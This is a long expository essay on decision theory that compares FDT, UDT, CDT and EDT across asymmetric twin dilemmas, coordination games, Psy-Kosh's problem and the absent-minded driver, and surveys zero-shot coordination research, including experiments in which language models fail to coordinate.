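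*P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is a graph of what depends on what, *x* is what she has observed, and *V* is the utility of the outcome. The expression with underlining stands for the variable in her model that represents FDT's output on exactly those inputs, and "do" sets that variable to *a*.

A new observation changes which variable the agent sets. Mira, as the guard, sets the output of FDT for "I am the guard", while Nora sets the output of FDT for "I am the inmate". Neither variable depends on the other, because a function can return "cooperate" for one role and "defect" for the other. The two variables are like the outputs of the calculators working on 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049.

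Mira therefore has to treat Nora's act as fixed. If she thinks that Nora will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating has an expected value of 4*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 8*q* − 4 for her, and defecting has an expected value of 6*q*. Defecting is better by 4 − 2*q*, which is always at least 2. The same calculation applies to Nora, so both defect. Mira gets 0 and Nora gets −1, when they could have had 4 and 3 by both cooperating.

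*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* concludes that Mira still can't treat Nora's output as depending on the guard's, even if some deeper computation, perhaps the general rules of FDT, determines both. When Mira supposes that the guard's output is "cooperate", she uses the "do" operation, which cuts the arrows leading into that variable. Her supposition therefore changes nothing about the deeper computation and can't affect Nora's output through it. If she instead used ordinary conditional probability, as an EDT agent does, "cooperate" could be evidence about the deeper computation, and therefore about Nora's output.

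Mira has another argument, which relies on these particular payoffs. In every corresponding case the guard gets exactly 1 more than the inmate, and the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Mira could therefore prove that any decision procedure that ignores zero points must return the same answer for both roles. She and Nora would then be computing the same thing in slightly different notation, and both would cooperate. Whether the 2017 formula allows this depends on how someone draws the graph *G*, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. They call working out such graphs perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The argument also works only when the two roles' payoffs differ by a constant or a change of scale. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* notes that most games, including prisoner's dilemmas, are asymmetric because people usually get at least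 slightly different utilities from the outcomes.

Choosing a policy before the draw solves the problem more simply. Each clone then has an even chance of either role, so she can value a policy by averaging the two payoffs:

| Policy | Inmate's payoff | Guard's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Only the inmate cooperates | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Only the guard cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
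| Both roles defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The best policy is to cooperate in either role, which is worth 3.5, compared with −0.5 for mutual defection. An agent who used the 2017 formula and knew that she was about to enter the guard and inmate dilemma would want to stop using the formula. This is a problem for the formula because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a rational agent acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act. They criticise CDT for advising its own followers to stop using it, and write that such a theory "is not a strong candidate for the normative theory of rational choice".

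*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* originally concluded that a self-modifying AI should use UDT or something like it rather than FDT. A commenter, Menotim, then quoted the footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT compares policies. Agents using that version would set a single variable for the whole policy, which determines both the guard's act and the inmate's, and they would cooperate. The writer accepted the correction and added it at the top of the post, but regretted that such an important distinction was missing from the paper's main formula. The regret seems fair. Comparing policies fixes the same fault in both FDT and UDT 1, but a reader who applies the published equation to two clones in different roles gets the wrong answer by FDT's own standard.

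### Raising the guard's reward for defecting

Comparing policies restores cooperation in this game, but a small change to the payoffs shows that it does not always lead both copies to cooperate. Suppose the guard gets 14 instead of 6 when she defects and the inmate cooperates, and all other payoffs stay the same. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

The policy in which only the inmate cooperates now has an average value of (−5 + 14) / 2 = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for mutual cooperation. The two policies tie when the guard's reward is 12. A clone choosing before the draw will therefore choose to cooperate if she becomes the inmate and defect if she becomes the guard. When Nora learns that she is the inmate, she gets −5 by following the policy, the worst payoff in the game, so that Mira can get 14, although Nora could have got −1 by defecting.

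This is a stranger demand than the one Parfit's hitchhiker faces. The hitchhiker also pays when she has nothing further to gain, but the driver she pays has just saved her life. Nora pays for a benefit that goes entirely to somebody else, and she has no chance of receiving it herself because she already knows that she is not the guard.

The case for following the best prior policy is that, over many games with fresh draws, clones who follow it average 4.5 each, while those who always cooperate average 3.5 and those who always defect average −0.5. Anyone choosing a program for herself before the draw would choose the first. But if Nora plays only once and cares only about what happens to her from now on, the average includes a payoff she will never receive.

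*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* compares choosing before one knows one's role to the method of the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who both asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would occupy. Their views recommend the same policy with the original payoffs but different policies with the new ones. Harsanyi thought that such people would maximise average utility, which with the new payoffs means sacrificing the inmate. Rawls thought that they would protect whoever ended up worst off, which means mutual cooperation, where nobody gets less than 3. FDT and UDT agents both maximise expected utility, so they choose the policy that Harsanyi's view recommends.

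### One utility function before the draw, two after it

Why can the clones agree on a policy before the draw and disagree afterwards, when nothing about their program has changed? Before the draw, "my payoff" means the same thing to each of them, an even chance of the inmate's payoff and an even chance of the guard's. Each values any policy *f* at

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{inmate}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_{\text{guard}}(f)$$

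Before Mira and Nora learn their roles, they assign the same value to any given policy, so they are playing a common-payoff game. Once they learn their roles, Mira uses "my payoff" to mean the guard's payoff, and Nora uses it to mean the inmate's. They now have different utility functions, and in the game with the higher reward, the outcome Mira likes best is the one Nora likes least.

This complicates the suggestion from the 2018 exchange that coordination belongs to decision theory if the agents share a utility function and to game theory if they don't. The guard and the inmate share a utility function before the draw but not after it. For copies with self-regarding goals, which theory applies therefore depends on whether they evaluate their options from the perspective they had before learning who they are or the one they have afterward.

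The draw also has to be fair. Suppose that Mira has an 80 per cent chance of becoming the guard and Nora a 20 per cent chance, and that both know this. In the game with the higher reward, Mira values the policy that sacrifices the inmate at 0.8 × 14 − 0.2 × 5 = 10.2 and mutual cooperation at 3.8. Nora values the sacrifice at 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.2 and mutual cooperation at 3.2. They therefore disagree about which policy is better even before the draw. They can share a utility function only if they judge the policies from an earlier point, when neither knew whether she was Mira or Nora.

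Some people who work on these theories think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would never face the conflict. Before observing anything, it would change its goal to a weighted average of what all its future copies want, with the weights set by its chance of being each one. Since copies reason identically at that stage, they would hardly need to bargain. But an agent may not be able to change its code until it has observed something, or may not know that anyone is going to copy it. A person who knew the draw was coming could promise to keep to the policy, but couldn't replace her own interests with the average.

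Dai thinks the difficulty is as much about goals as about decision theory. He has said that a UDT agent can value some of its copies more than others, but the weights must stay the same whatever it observes. That rules out a goal like Nora's, which shifts all its weight to the inmate once she learns that she is the inmate. Dai thinks humans seem to have goals of that kind. He doesn't think they should fall back on CDT, because a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would choose to stop being a CDT agent. He regards what they should do instead as a large open problem.

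## Different programs with the same goal

Copies can predict each other because they run the same program. Ana and Ben, the two rescuers, share only a goal, so Ana can't find out what Ben will do by examining her own reasoning. A game with two buttons, which came up earlier with numbered copies as the players, shows how far a shared goal can take them. Ana and Ben sit in separate rooms, and each presses one button:

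| | Ben presses 1 | Ben presses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana presses 1** | $100 each | Nothing |
| **Ana presses 2** | Nothing | $200 each |

Both agents always receive the same amount, so they rank the outcomes identically even if each cares only about its own money. We can therefore treat this as a common-payoff game.

"Both press 1" and "both press 2" are both Nash equilibria. Let *p* be the probability Ana gives to Ben pressing button 2. Pressing 2 is then worth $200 × *p* to her, and pressing 1 is worth $100 × (1 − *p*). Button 2 is better when

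$$200p > 100(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Ana doesn't need much confidence in Ben, but working out her best reply won't tell her what *p* is. As with the numbered copies, if each expects the other to press 1, both press it and get $100 each, and both predictions come true. In a third equilibrium, each presses 2 with probability exactly 1/3 and gets about $67 on average, which is less than they would get if both pressed 1.

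### Aiming for the best outcome

*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* (cousin_it, 2018) argues that players in a common-payoff game can aim for the best outcome without sharing any code. Let *u* be the utility function they all share, and let *s*\* be the profile (a list of strategies, one for each player) with the highest *u*. If one player changes strategy and the others don't, the new profile can't have a higher *u* than *s*\*. No player can gain by changing alone, so *s*\* is a Nash equilibrium. The strategies can be whole policies, so the argument also applies to Wei Dai's coordination game.

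An agent who accepts this follows the simplest equilibrium that gives everyone the highest expected utility. cousin_it had told people for years that they couldn't use UDT in real life, because they would have to prove detailed theorems about other people's minds. The new version works with any players who are "rational enough and have no incentive to cheat you".

At first, cousin_it claimed that an agent no longer needs to assume that the others use UDT. A commenter objected that the argument only justifies that assumption, without removing the need for it. If Ben has decided to press 1 for some reason, Ana gets nothing by pressing 2. In reply, cousin_it agreed that "justified in assuming" sounded right, and added that he was very unsure about the idea and kept changing his mind.

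The commenter was right. The proof assumes that Ben plays his part and shows only that Ana then has no reason to depart from hers. Still, this assumption is much easier to satisfy than shared code. Ana only has to think it more than one-third likely that Ben will press 2, and it doesn't matter to her whether he does so because he is a UDT agent or just because he likes large numbers.

Another participant hoped to supply the missing belief with a "cooperative oracle", an idealised device that agents consult for probabilities about one another's choices. The oracle would choose probabilities that lead to an equilibrium roughly as good as any available, and agents who used them to maximise expected utility would press 2. But cousin_it had lost interest in oracles as a general approach. He thought an oracle could get players out of mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma only by steering them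 towards good outcomes itself, which amounts to imposing a solution from above.

### A boundary at shared goals

By then cousin_it had given up on reducing game theory to decision theory, a reduction he compared to going back from Einstein to Newton. He wanted to find the part of game theory that decision theory can handle, and he concluded that it was the games whose players share a goal. When players share a utility function, Ana can identify the best profile without asking whether Ben would prefer another. When they don't, a different profile may be best for each player, and a player may gain by abandoning the profile that the others are relying on.

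This boundary leaves out the prisoner's dilemma, even between twins. cousin_it at first found excluding the symmetric case "a bit worrying", but later called the exclusion a useful check on his idea. To cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without being cheated, players need detailed proofs about each other, whereas nobody can profit from cheating in a common-payoff game. This fits the earlier cases. Mira and Nora needed shared code to cooperate because their utility functions differed. Ana and Ben share a utility function, so they can coordinate without knowing each other's code.

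He also suggested extending the argument to players with different utility functions, as long as some group of them can jointly secure each member's highest possible expected utility. The usual example is the stag hunt. In the version from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 3 and the other gets 0. Their utility functions differ because each prefers the mismatch in which the other hunts stag. But 4 is the most either can get, and both get it if they hunt stag together. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, no outcome gives both players their highest payoff.

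The hunters need more trust than Ana and Ben do, although cousin_it thought this extension should be obvious. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* and hunting hare 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is better only if *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call hunting stag "payoff-dominant", because both hunters get more in that equilibrium, and hunting hare "risk-dominant", because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either.

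In the button game, button 2 is better on both counts, and this is no accident. Suppose two players with a shared utility function get *a* if both press 1, the larger amount *b* if both press 2, and *c* for either mismatch, where *c* is less than *a*. Pressing 2 is then best when *p* is above

$$\frac{a-c}{(a-c)+(b-c)}$$

which is always less than one half. In such games the better match is also the safer one to aim for. The hunters have no such guarantee, so there is more reason to draw a boundary at shared goals than there is to extend it to every group that can secure its favourite outcome.

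### Other routes to the better button

Game theorists and economists had been looking for reasons to press button 2 long before this. In 1988, Harsanyi and another economist, Reinhard Selten, published a general theory of how to choose among equilibria, with payoff dominance as one of its criteria. If both players accept this criterion, and each knows that the other does, *p* is 1 and the problem is solved. But payoff dominance is an addition to the principle of maximising expected utility, since a player who ignores it and presses 1, expecting the other to press 1, still maximises her expected utility.

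Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold changed the question the player asks. In their theories of team reasoning, Ana asks "What should we do?" before she asks what she should do. *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) sets out the reasoning in steps, which in the button game look like this:

1. Ana and Ben are the members of a team, and each identifies with it.
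2. The team must choose among four combinations of buttons.
3. The team prefers the combination with the highest total, which is "both press 2".
4. Each member wants to do what the team prefers, so each presses 2.

Ana doesn't have to estimate *p*, but she has to believe that Ben is reasoning as part of the team. According to *Universalizing and The We*, Bacharach represented this as the probability that a person thinks in terms of "we". He took that probability as given, was dissatisfied with doing so, and tried unsuccessfully to explain where it comes from.

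If each player reasons as a team member with probability *w* and otherwise presses 1, a team plan of pressing 2 is worth $200 × *w*² + $100 × (1 − *w*)² to each player, while a plan of pressing 1 always yields $100 each. Pressing 2 is the better plan only if *w* is above 2/3. This is stricter than Ana's earlier condition that *p* exceed 1/3, because the team compares plans for both players, and the plan of pressing 1 guarantees a match. Ana held Ben's behaviour fixed and compared only her own two buttons.

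*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) criticises team reasoning for being too permissive. If an outcome can't be improved for one player without making another worse off, we can invent a team utility function that justifies choosing it. This is a serious problem in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to decide how much each player's money counts. The problem disappears in a common-payoff game, because the team can use the utility function the players already share.

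A third approach is to universalise, which means asking what would happen if everyone did as you do. In the economist John Roemer's version, players compare only situations in which everyone acts the same way. Ana then compares $100 with $200 and presses 2. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, also economists, allow for degrees of universalising. Their agent gives weight *k* to what she would get if everyone copied her and weight 1 − *k* to what she expects to get with her actual partner.

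An FDT agent playing against her twin makes the same comparison as Roemer's agent, but she has a reason to, because one function determines both choices. A universaliser makes this comparison whoever her partner is, which can cost her money. Suppose Ana is certain that Ben will press 1. Under Alger and Weibull's rule, button 1 is worth $100 to her and button 2 is worth *k* × $200, so if *k* is more than one half, she presses 2 and gets nothing. Universalising also does poorly when people need to act differently. If the rescuers compare only policies that both could follow, the best they can do is each toss a coin. Team reasoners can consider "Ana north, Ben south", but they have no more reason to choose it than "Ana south, Ben north".

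### When both matches are equally good

The same difficulty arises in the button game if both matches pay $200. Payoff dominance, team reasoning and universalising no longer favour either button. cousin_it's argument doesn't settle the choice either, because two profiles share the highest utility. His advice to take the "simplest" equilibrium helps only if Ana and Ben find the same one simplest. If each presses a button at random, they match half the time and expect $100 each. With ten equally good buttons, they would match one time in ten.

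In the discussion of his post, cousin_it called tie-breaking a technical assumption that every decision theory needs. That is fair for a single agent, who can break a tie however she likes, and for two copies whose shared rule doesn't involve chance. But Ana and Ben have no shared rule. They know from their shared goal that they need to match, but not how, so breaking the tie is the whole problem for them.

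They can solve it with information that isn't in the payoffs, such as the options' labels. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs match, but people often succeed because they tend to pick 1, 50 or 100.

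A convention can also break the tie. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises David Lewis's idea of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. For example, each driver has a good reason to drive on the right as long as the others do. Conventions can also keep people at a worse equilibrium. If everyone Ana knows has always pressed button 1, she may reasonably put *p* below 1/3 even when button 2 pays twice as much.

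If Ana and Ben can talk, the problem is nearly trivial. Ana says "I'll press 2", and Ben can believe her because a lie would hurt her as much as him. But they need a common language, which is itself a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses English and French as an example of two conventions that agents might follow when a task requires them to communicate.

### Partners trained apart

AI researchers encounter these ties when they train programs to play cooperative games. The standard method is self-play, in which a program plays with itself many times and adjusts its strategy to score higher. Two programs trained separately in this way have the same goal, but random differences during training can leave them with incompatible strategies.

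*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game of ten levers to show how programs with the same goal can fail to coordinate. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained by self-play settled on one of the nine and scored 1 with their training partners, but they failed to coordinate with programs from other training runs. Two players who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they score 0.9 every time.

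The advice to follow a profile that gives everyone the highest utility works poorly here, because nine profiles do so and the players are much better off aiming for one that doesn't. The advice should instead be something like "choose the best profile that everyone can pick out". A team reasoner can easily accept this, since a plan that the members can't carry out is not a good plan for the team.

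Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, called other-play, that makes programs find such strategies themselves. In each training game, the computer randomly relabels the options separately for each partner, in ways that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. A habit such as "pull the third lever" then stops working, because one partner's third lever may be the other's seventh. The 0.9 lever keeps its distinctive payoff whatever its label, and in 30 training runs the programs learned to pull it.

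They also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The highest possible score is 25. For each training method they produced twelve programs, using four network designs and three random starting points for each, and compared how the programs scored with their training partners and with one another:

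| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an added card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play programs had developed private codes. One used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took the hint to mean "play your second card". Sharing a goal and a training method was not enough for them to coordinate. People also did better with the other-play program. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The test was small, but other-play did better in 15 of the 20 matched comparisons and worse in only 3.

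Other-play doesn't remove every tie. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 point in a round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They have to start at random, and if they miss, both choose at random again. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either policy averages half a point over the game, and other-play can produce either one. But when a player who repeats meets one who switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, so they average minus half a point.

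Treutlein and colleagues solved this by having all the designers score policies with the same randomly generated formula. Each designer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this method is the best possible one when designers can agree on a training method but not on names for the options. In tests with 320 trained policies for each of two small games, the method came close to the best possible score.

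Even so, they didn't find this answer satisfactory. Designers who can agree on an arbitrary formula have arranged their conventions in advance, which the problem was supposed to rule out. They suggested letting designers share general ideas but no code, parameters or random numbers, and admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. "Repeat what worked" seems to count as a general idea, as "take the simplest equilibrium" was meant to. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) offers a different way to break ties that remain once arbitrary conventions are gone. It uses what both agents are attending to as a signal from the situation itself.

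### Language models as partners

Language models read the rules of a game as text, so they can use labels that other-play would scramble, but they may disagree about which labels matter. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for a lever game in which one lever paid the most, 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid 1.01. They failed to match even though they had the same goal and the game had a single best profile, which means cousin_it's original argument applies without any tie to break. Being "rational enough" therefore has to include looking for the same kind of reason as your partner, which a shared goal doesn't guarantee.

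The models did no better in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall and let Bob see. If they had agreed on what the light means, they would score 10 every time. Without an agreement, the light is as likely to mislead Bob as to help him, so Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, treated cat as the usual meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning.

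GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but only about 5 per cent of the time when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob couldn't learn anything from the light. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told 13 models that the other player was running the same model, and shuffled the names of the options so that a habit of choosing the first one couldn't be mistaken for coordination. On a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best possible result, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. Several smaller models did well when both players had to choose the same option but scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones.

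These results are compatible. Two runs of one language model are not exact copies in FDT's sense, because each run involves some randomness. They can coordinate if the model has a stable preference for one option, but in Cat & Dog, GPT-5.2 wrongly assumed that it had a natural code.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help programs coordinate, because they may still lack a shared sense of which answer stands out. Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as someone else. When the instructions asked players to coordinate, the main group of models did about as well as people on questions from an experiment in Amsterdam. People did clearly better on questions from Nottingham, where the answers that stood out depended more on culture. Longer reasoning didn't improve the scores of GPT-oss-120B, which often produced an elaborate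 argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking the models for the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human level or above.

Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short written principle, which was to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. This is close to what Treutlein and colleagues had in mind, since designers could agree on the principle without sharing code. Models given the principle consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But the principle also made the models too cautious, and they kept taking the safe option in games where they had time to develop a convention during play.

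## The same goal with different information

When Ana and Ben chose between two buttons, each knew everything relevant except what the other would do. But agents who share a goal often have different information, and one of them may learn something that makes the group's best plan look like a mistake to that agent.

Suppose Ana is one of ten people who all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go to separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes one of the ten a decider, chosen at random. If it lands tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person only whether she is a decider herself, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". The charity receives:

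| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| **Every decider says yea** | $100 | $1,000 |
| **Every decider says nay** | $700 | $700 |
| **The deciders disagree** | Can't happen | Nothing |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose nay, because it is worth $700 for certain. Yea has an expected value of only 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550.

Ana then learns that she is a decider. She had a 90 per cent chance of becoming one after tails and a 10 per cent chance after heads, so by Bayes' rule

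$$P(\text{tails} \mid \text{decider}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

"Yea" now seems worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. Every other decider can do the same calculation. If they all act on it, the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700, although nobody's goal has changed.

### From copies to marbles

Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics* introduced the puzzle with twenty copies of one person, who wake in 18 green rooms and 2 red ones or the reverse, depending on an unknown binary digit of pi. He asks the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one, and he acts only if they all say yes. Before the experiment, a plan to say yes has an expected value of −$20 to someone who cares about all the copies. A copy that wakes in a green room and updates to 90 per cent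 confidence that 18 rooms are green values the same plan at +$5.60. Yudkowsky saw this as an argument against updating on "anthropic" evidence, which comes from one's own existence or position as an observer.

In *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, a commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that the copying was irrelevant. Twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket containing either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red, and those with green marbles could face the same question. A green marble is ordinary evidence about the bucket, yet the conflict remains. People also call the later charity version Psy-Kosh's problem, but the sums of money in it are not his.

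Psy-Kosh's reply makes Yudkowsky's remedy much less attractive, because nobody wants to stop learning from evidence as ordinary as marbles. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* warns against declaring standard methods flawed whenever a tricky case leads someone to misapply them. That warning seems right here, but we still have to find where the methods were misapplied.

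### What the $910 leaves out

Ana's 90 per cent is correct. Twenty typical games include ten tails games, with 90 deciders between them, and ten heads games, with 10. The trouble is that $910 is what yea is worth if the other deciders also say yea, while $700 is what nay is worth if they also say nay. Here is the full set of values for Ana once she knows she is a decider:

| | Any other deciders say yea | Any other deciders say nay |
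|---|---|---|
| **Ana says yea** | $910 | $10 |
| **Ana says nay** | $70 | $700 |

If the others are going to say yea, Ana should not switch to nay alone, even if she knows that nay was the better plan for the group. Her nay would cancel the $1,000 donation if the coin landed tails and leave a 10 per cent chance of $700. If each of the others says yea independently with probability *q*, yea is the better vote for her when *q* is above about 0.71.

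"All yea" and "all nay" are therefore both Nash equilibria, and Ana's table makes yea look like the better one. We can draw the same table from the point of view she had before learning her role:

| | The others plan to say yea | The others plan to say nay |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana plans to say yea** | $550 | $355 |
| **Ana plans to say nay** | $130 | $700 |

Each figure is an average of the games in which Ana is a decider and the equally common games in which she isn't. When she isn't, the coin has usually landed heads, so the charity gets only $190 on average if the others say yea, but $700 if they say nay. Ana's own plan makes no difference to those games, so she can ignore them when working out her best reply to the others, and her best replies are the same in both tables. But those games count heavily against yea when she is choosing a plan for everyone, so the updated calculation is wrong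 to ignore them there.

Those games still matter after Ana learns that she is a decider, even though she can then rule them out, because whoever is the sole decider after heads has received exactly the same news. If "yea" is the right response to that news, the sole decider says it too. In every game, nine of the ten people guess the coin correctly from their roles, but in half of the games the tenth, who guesses wrong, has the only vote.

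An EDT agent who expected the other deciders to vote as she did would still say yea, because learning that she had said yea would raise her estimate of the donation to $910. She would have to accept that she and others like her do worse over many games than people who keep to the original plan. Nora, as the inmate in the earlier dilemma, had a selfish reason to regret the plan she had made before the draw, but Ana has none because she wants the charity to get the money whoever decides.

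Another way to correct the calculation is to give each decider only a share of the credit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested something like this to Yudkowsky in conversation, for a version of the puzzle in which the copies want paperclips. Yudkowsky disliked the idea at first, but it gives the right answer here. If Ana takes credit for one-ninth of the donation after tails and all of it after heads, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are one-fifth of $550 and $700, because there are five deciders on average.

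cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, avoids the updated probabilities altogether. He treats the ten people as one player who makes all their choices but can't tell certain decision points apart. Game theorists call such a group of points an information set. The player needs one rule for each set, and cousin_it selects the rules that give the best expected result from the start of the game. Nobody has to work out the chance of being at a particular point. This is the policy comparison of UDT 1.1 in the language of game theory, and it also solves Dai's game with the numbered copies.

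### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a puzzle in 1997 in which the deciders are one person. A driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. She can't tell the exits apart, and at the second she won't remember having passed the first. *The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz, 2008) uses payoffs of 0 for taking the first exit, which leads to a disastrous area, 4 for getting home, and 1 for driving to the end, where there is a motel.

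If she always exits she gets 0, and if she never exits she gets 1. She can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit. If *b* is the probability of driving on, her expected payoff is

$$4b(1-b) + b^2 = 4b - 3b^2$$

This is highest when *b* is 2/3, and the trip is then worth 4/3.

When she reaches an exit, she may be tempted to calculate again. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *b*, so she might give probability 1/(1 + *b*) to being at the first. If she also assumes that she will use the same coin at both exits, the expected payoff becomes

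$$\frac{2(4b-3b^2)}{1+b}$$

This is highest when *b* is about 0.53, so she seems to have a reason to change coins, although she has learned nothing she didn't expect. She has double-counted the trips that reach the second exit, once for each time she chooses. Similarly, in the charity problem, nine deciders each counted the same $1,000.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who work on game theory, proposed that she should vary only her present choice. Let *c* be the probability of driving on at the other exit. Her expected payoff is then

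$$\frac{4b - 6bc + 4c}{1+c}$$

If *c* is below 2/3, she should drive on now with probability 1, and if it is above 2/3, she should exit with probability 1. If it is exactly 2/3, every value of *b* is equally good. So the original plan is the only one she has no reason to depart from. Schwarz finds this unsatisfying, and asks how she can be certain that she would choose the coin with *b* = 2/3 if every coin is equally good.

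Schwarz prefers to change the probabilities. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the two main rules for working out which observer one is likely to be. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent reasons as if she were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, so histories with more observers get more weight. With the best coin, SIA gives the driver a probability of 3/5 of being at the first exit. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probability of each history and divides it equally among the observers in that history. Her probability of being at the first exit is then 1/3, from trips that end there, plus half of the 2/3 for trips that reach both exits, which makes 2/3. Schwarz shows that if she uses SSA and assumes the same coin at both exits, she gets 4*b* − 3*b*² again, which removes the conflict.

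The driver can therefore weight histories by their number of observers and hold her other choice fixed, or leave the histories unweighted and let both choices vary together. She goes wrong if she weights the histories and also lets both choices vary together. Armstrong makes a similar but more general point, that an EDT agent using SSA usually reaches the same decisions as a CDT agent using SIA.

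Ana made the driver's mistake, since her 90 per cent probability of tails gives tails nine times as much weight as heads. Changing her belief wouldn't fix this, because she and her colleagues are distinct people, and 90 per cent is the right probability for her to use if she bets her own money on the coin. She has to keep that belief when replying to the others, but compare group plans by their value before the draw.

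### Taylor's theorem

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proves a general version of the result about the driver. She considered an agent who moves through a series of states and sees only the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. Several states may produce the same observation. A policy π gives the probability of each act after each observation, and a UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated at the start.

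Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times the agent will visit state *s*, and let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected utility of doing *a* in that state once and following π everywhere else. SIA makes the probability of being in a state proportional to $F_\pi(s)$. A CDT agent who sees *o* therefore looks for the act with the highest value of

$$\sum_{s \text{ that produce } o} F_\pi(s)\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

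Taylor proved that every act a UDT agent might take passes this test. If her policy sometimes selected an act *a* after observing *o*, but another act *a*′ scored higher, she could shift a little probability from *a* to *a*′. For a small enough shift, her expected utility at the start would rise by the size of the shift multiplied by the difference between the two scores. But her policy is already the best one available, so no such *a*′ exists.

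The theorem also covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. A CDT agent who can't tell whether she is the copy has a causal reason to take one box, because her choice might determine what goes into it. The agreement between UDT and CDT in these cases depends on the agent having the right self-locating probabilities and already following the right policy.

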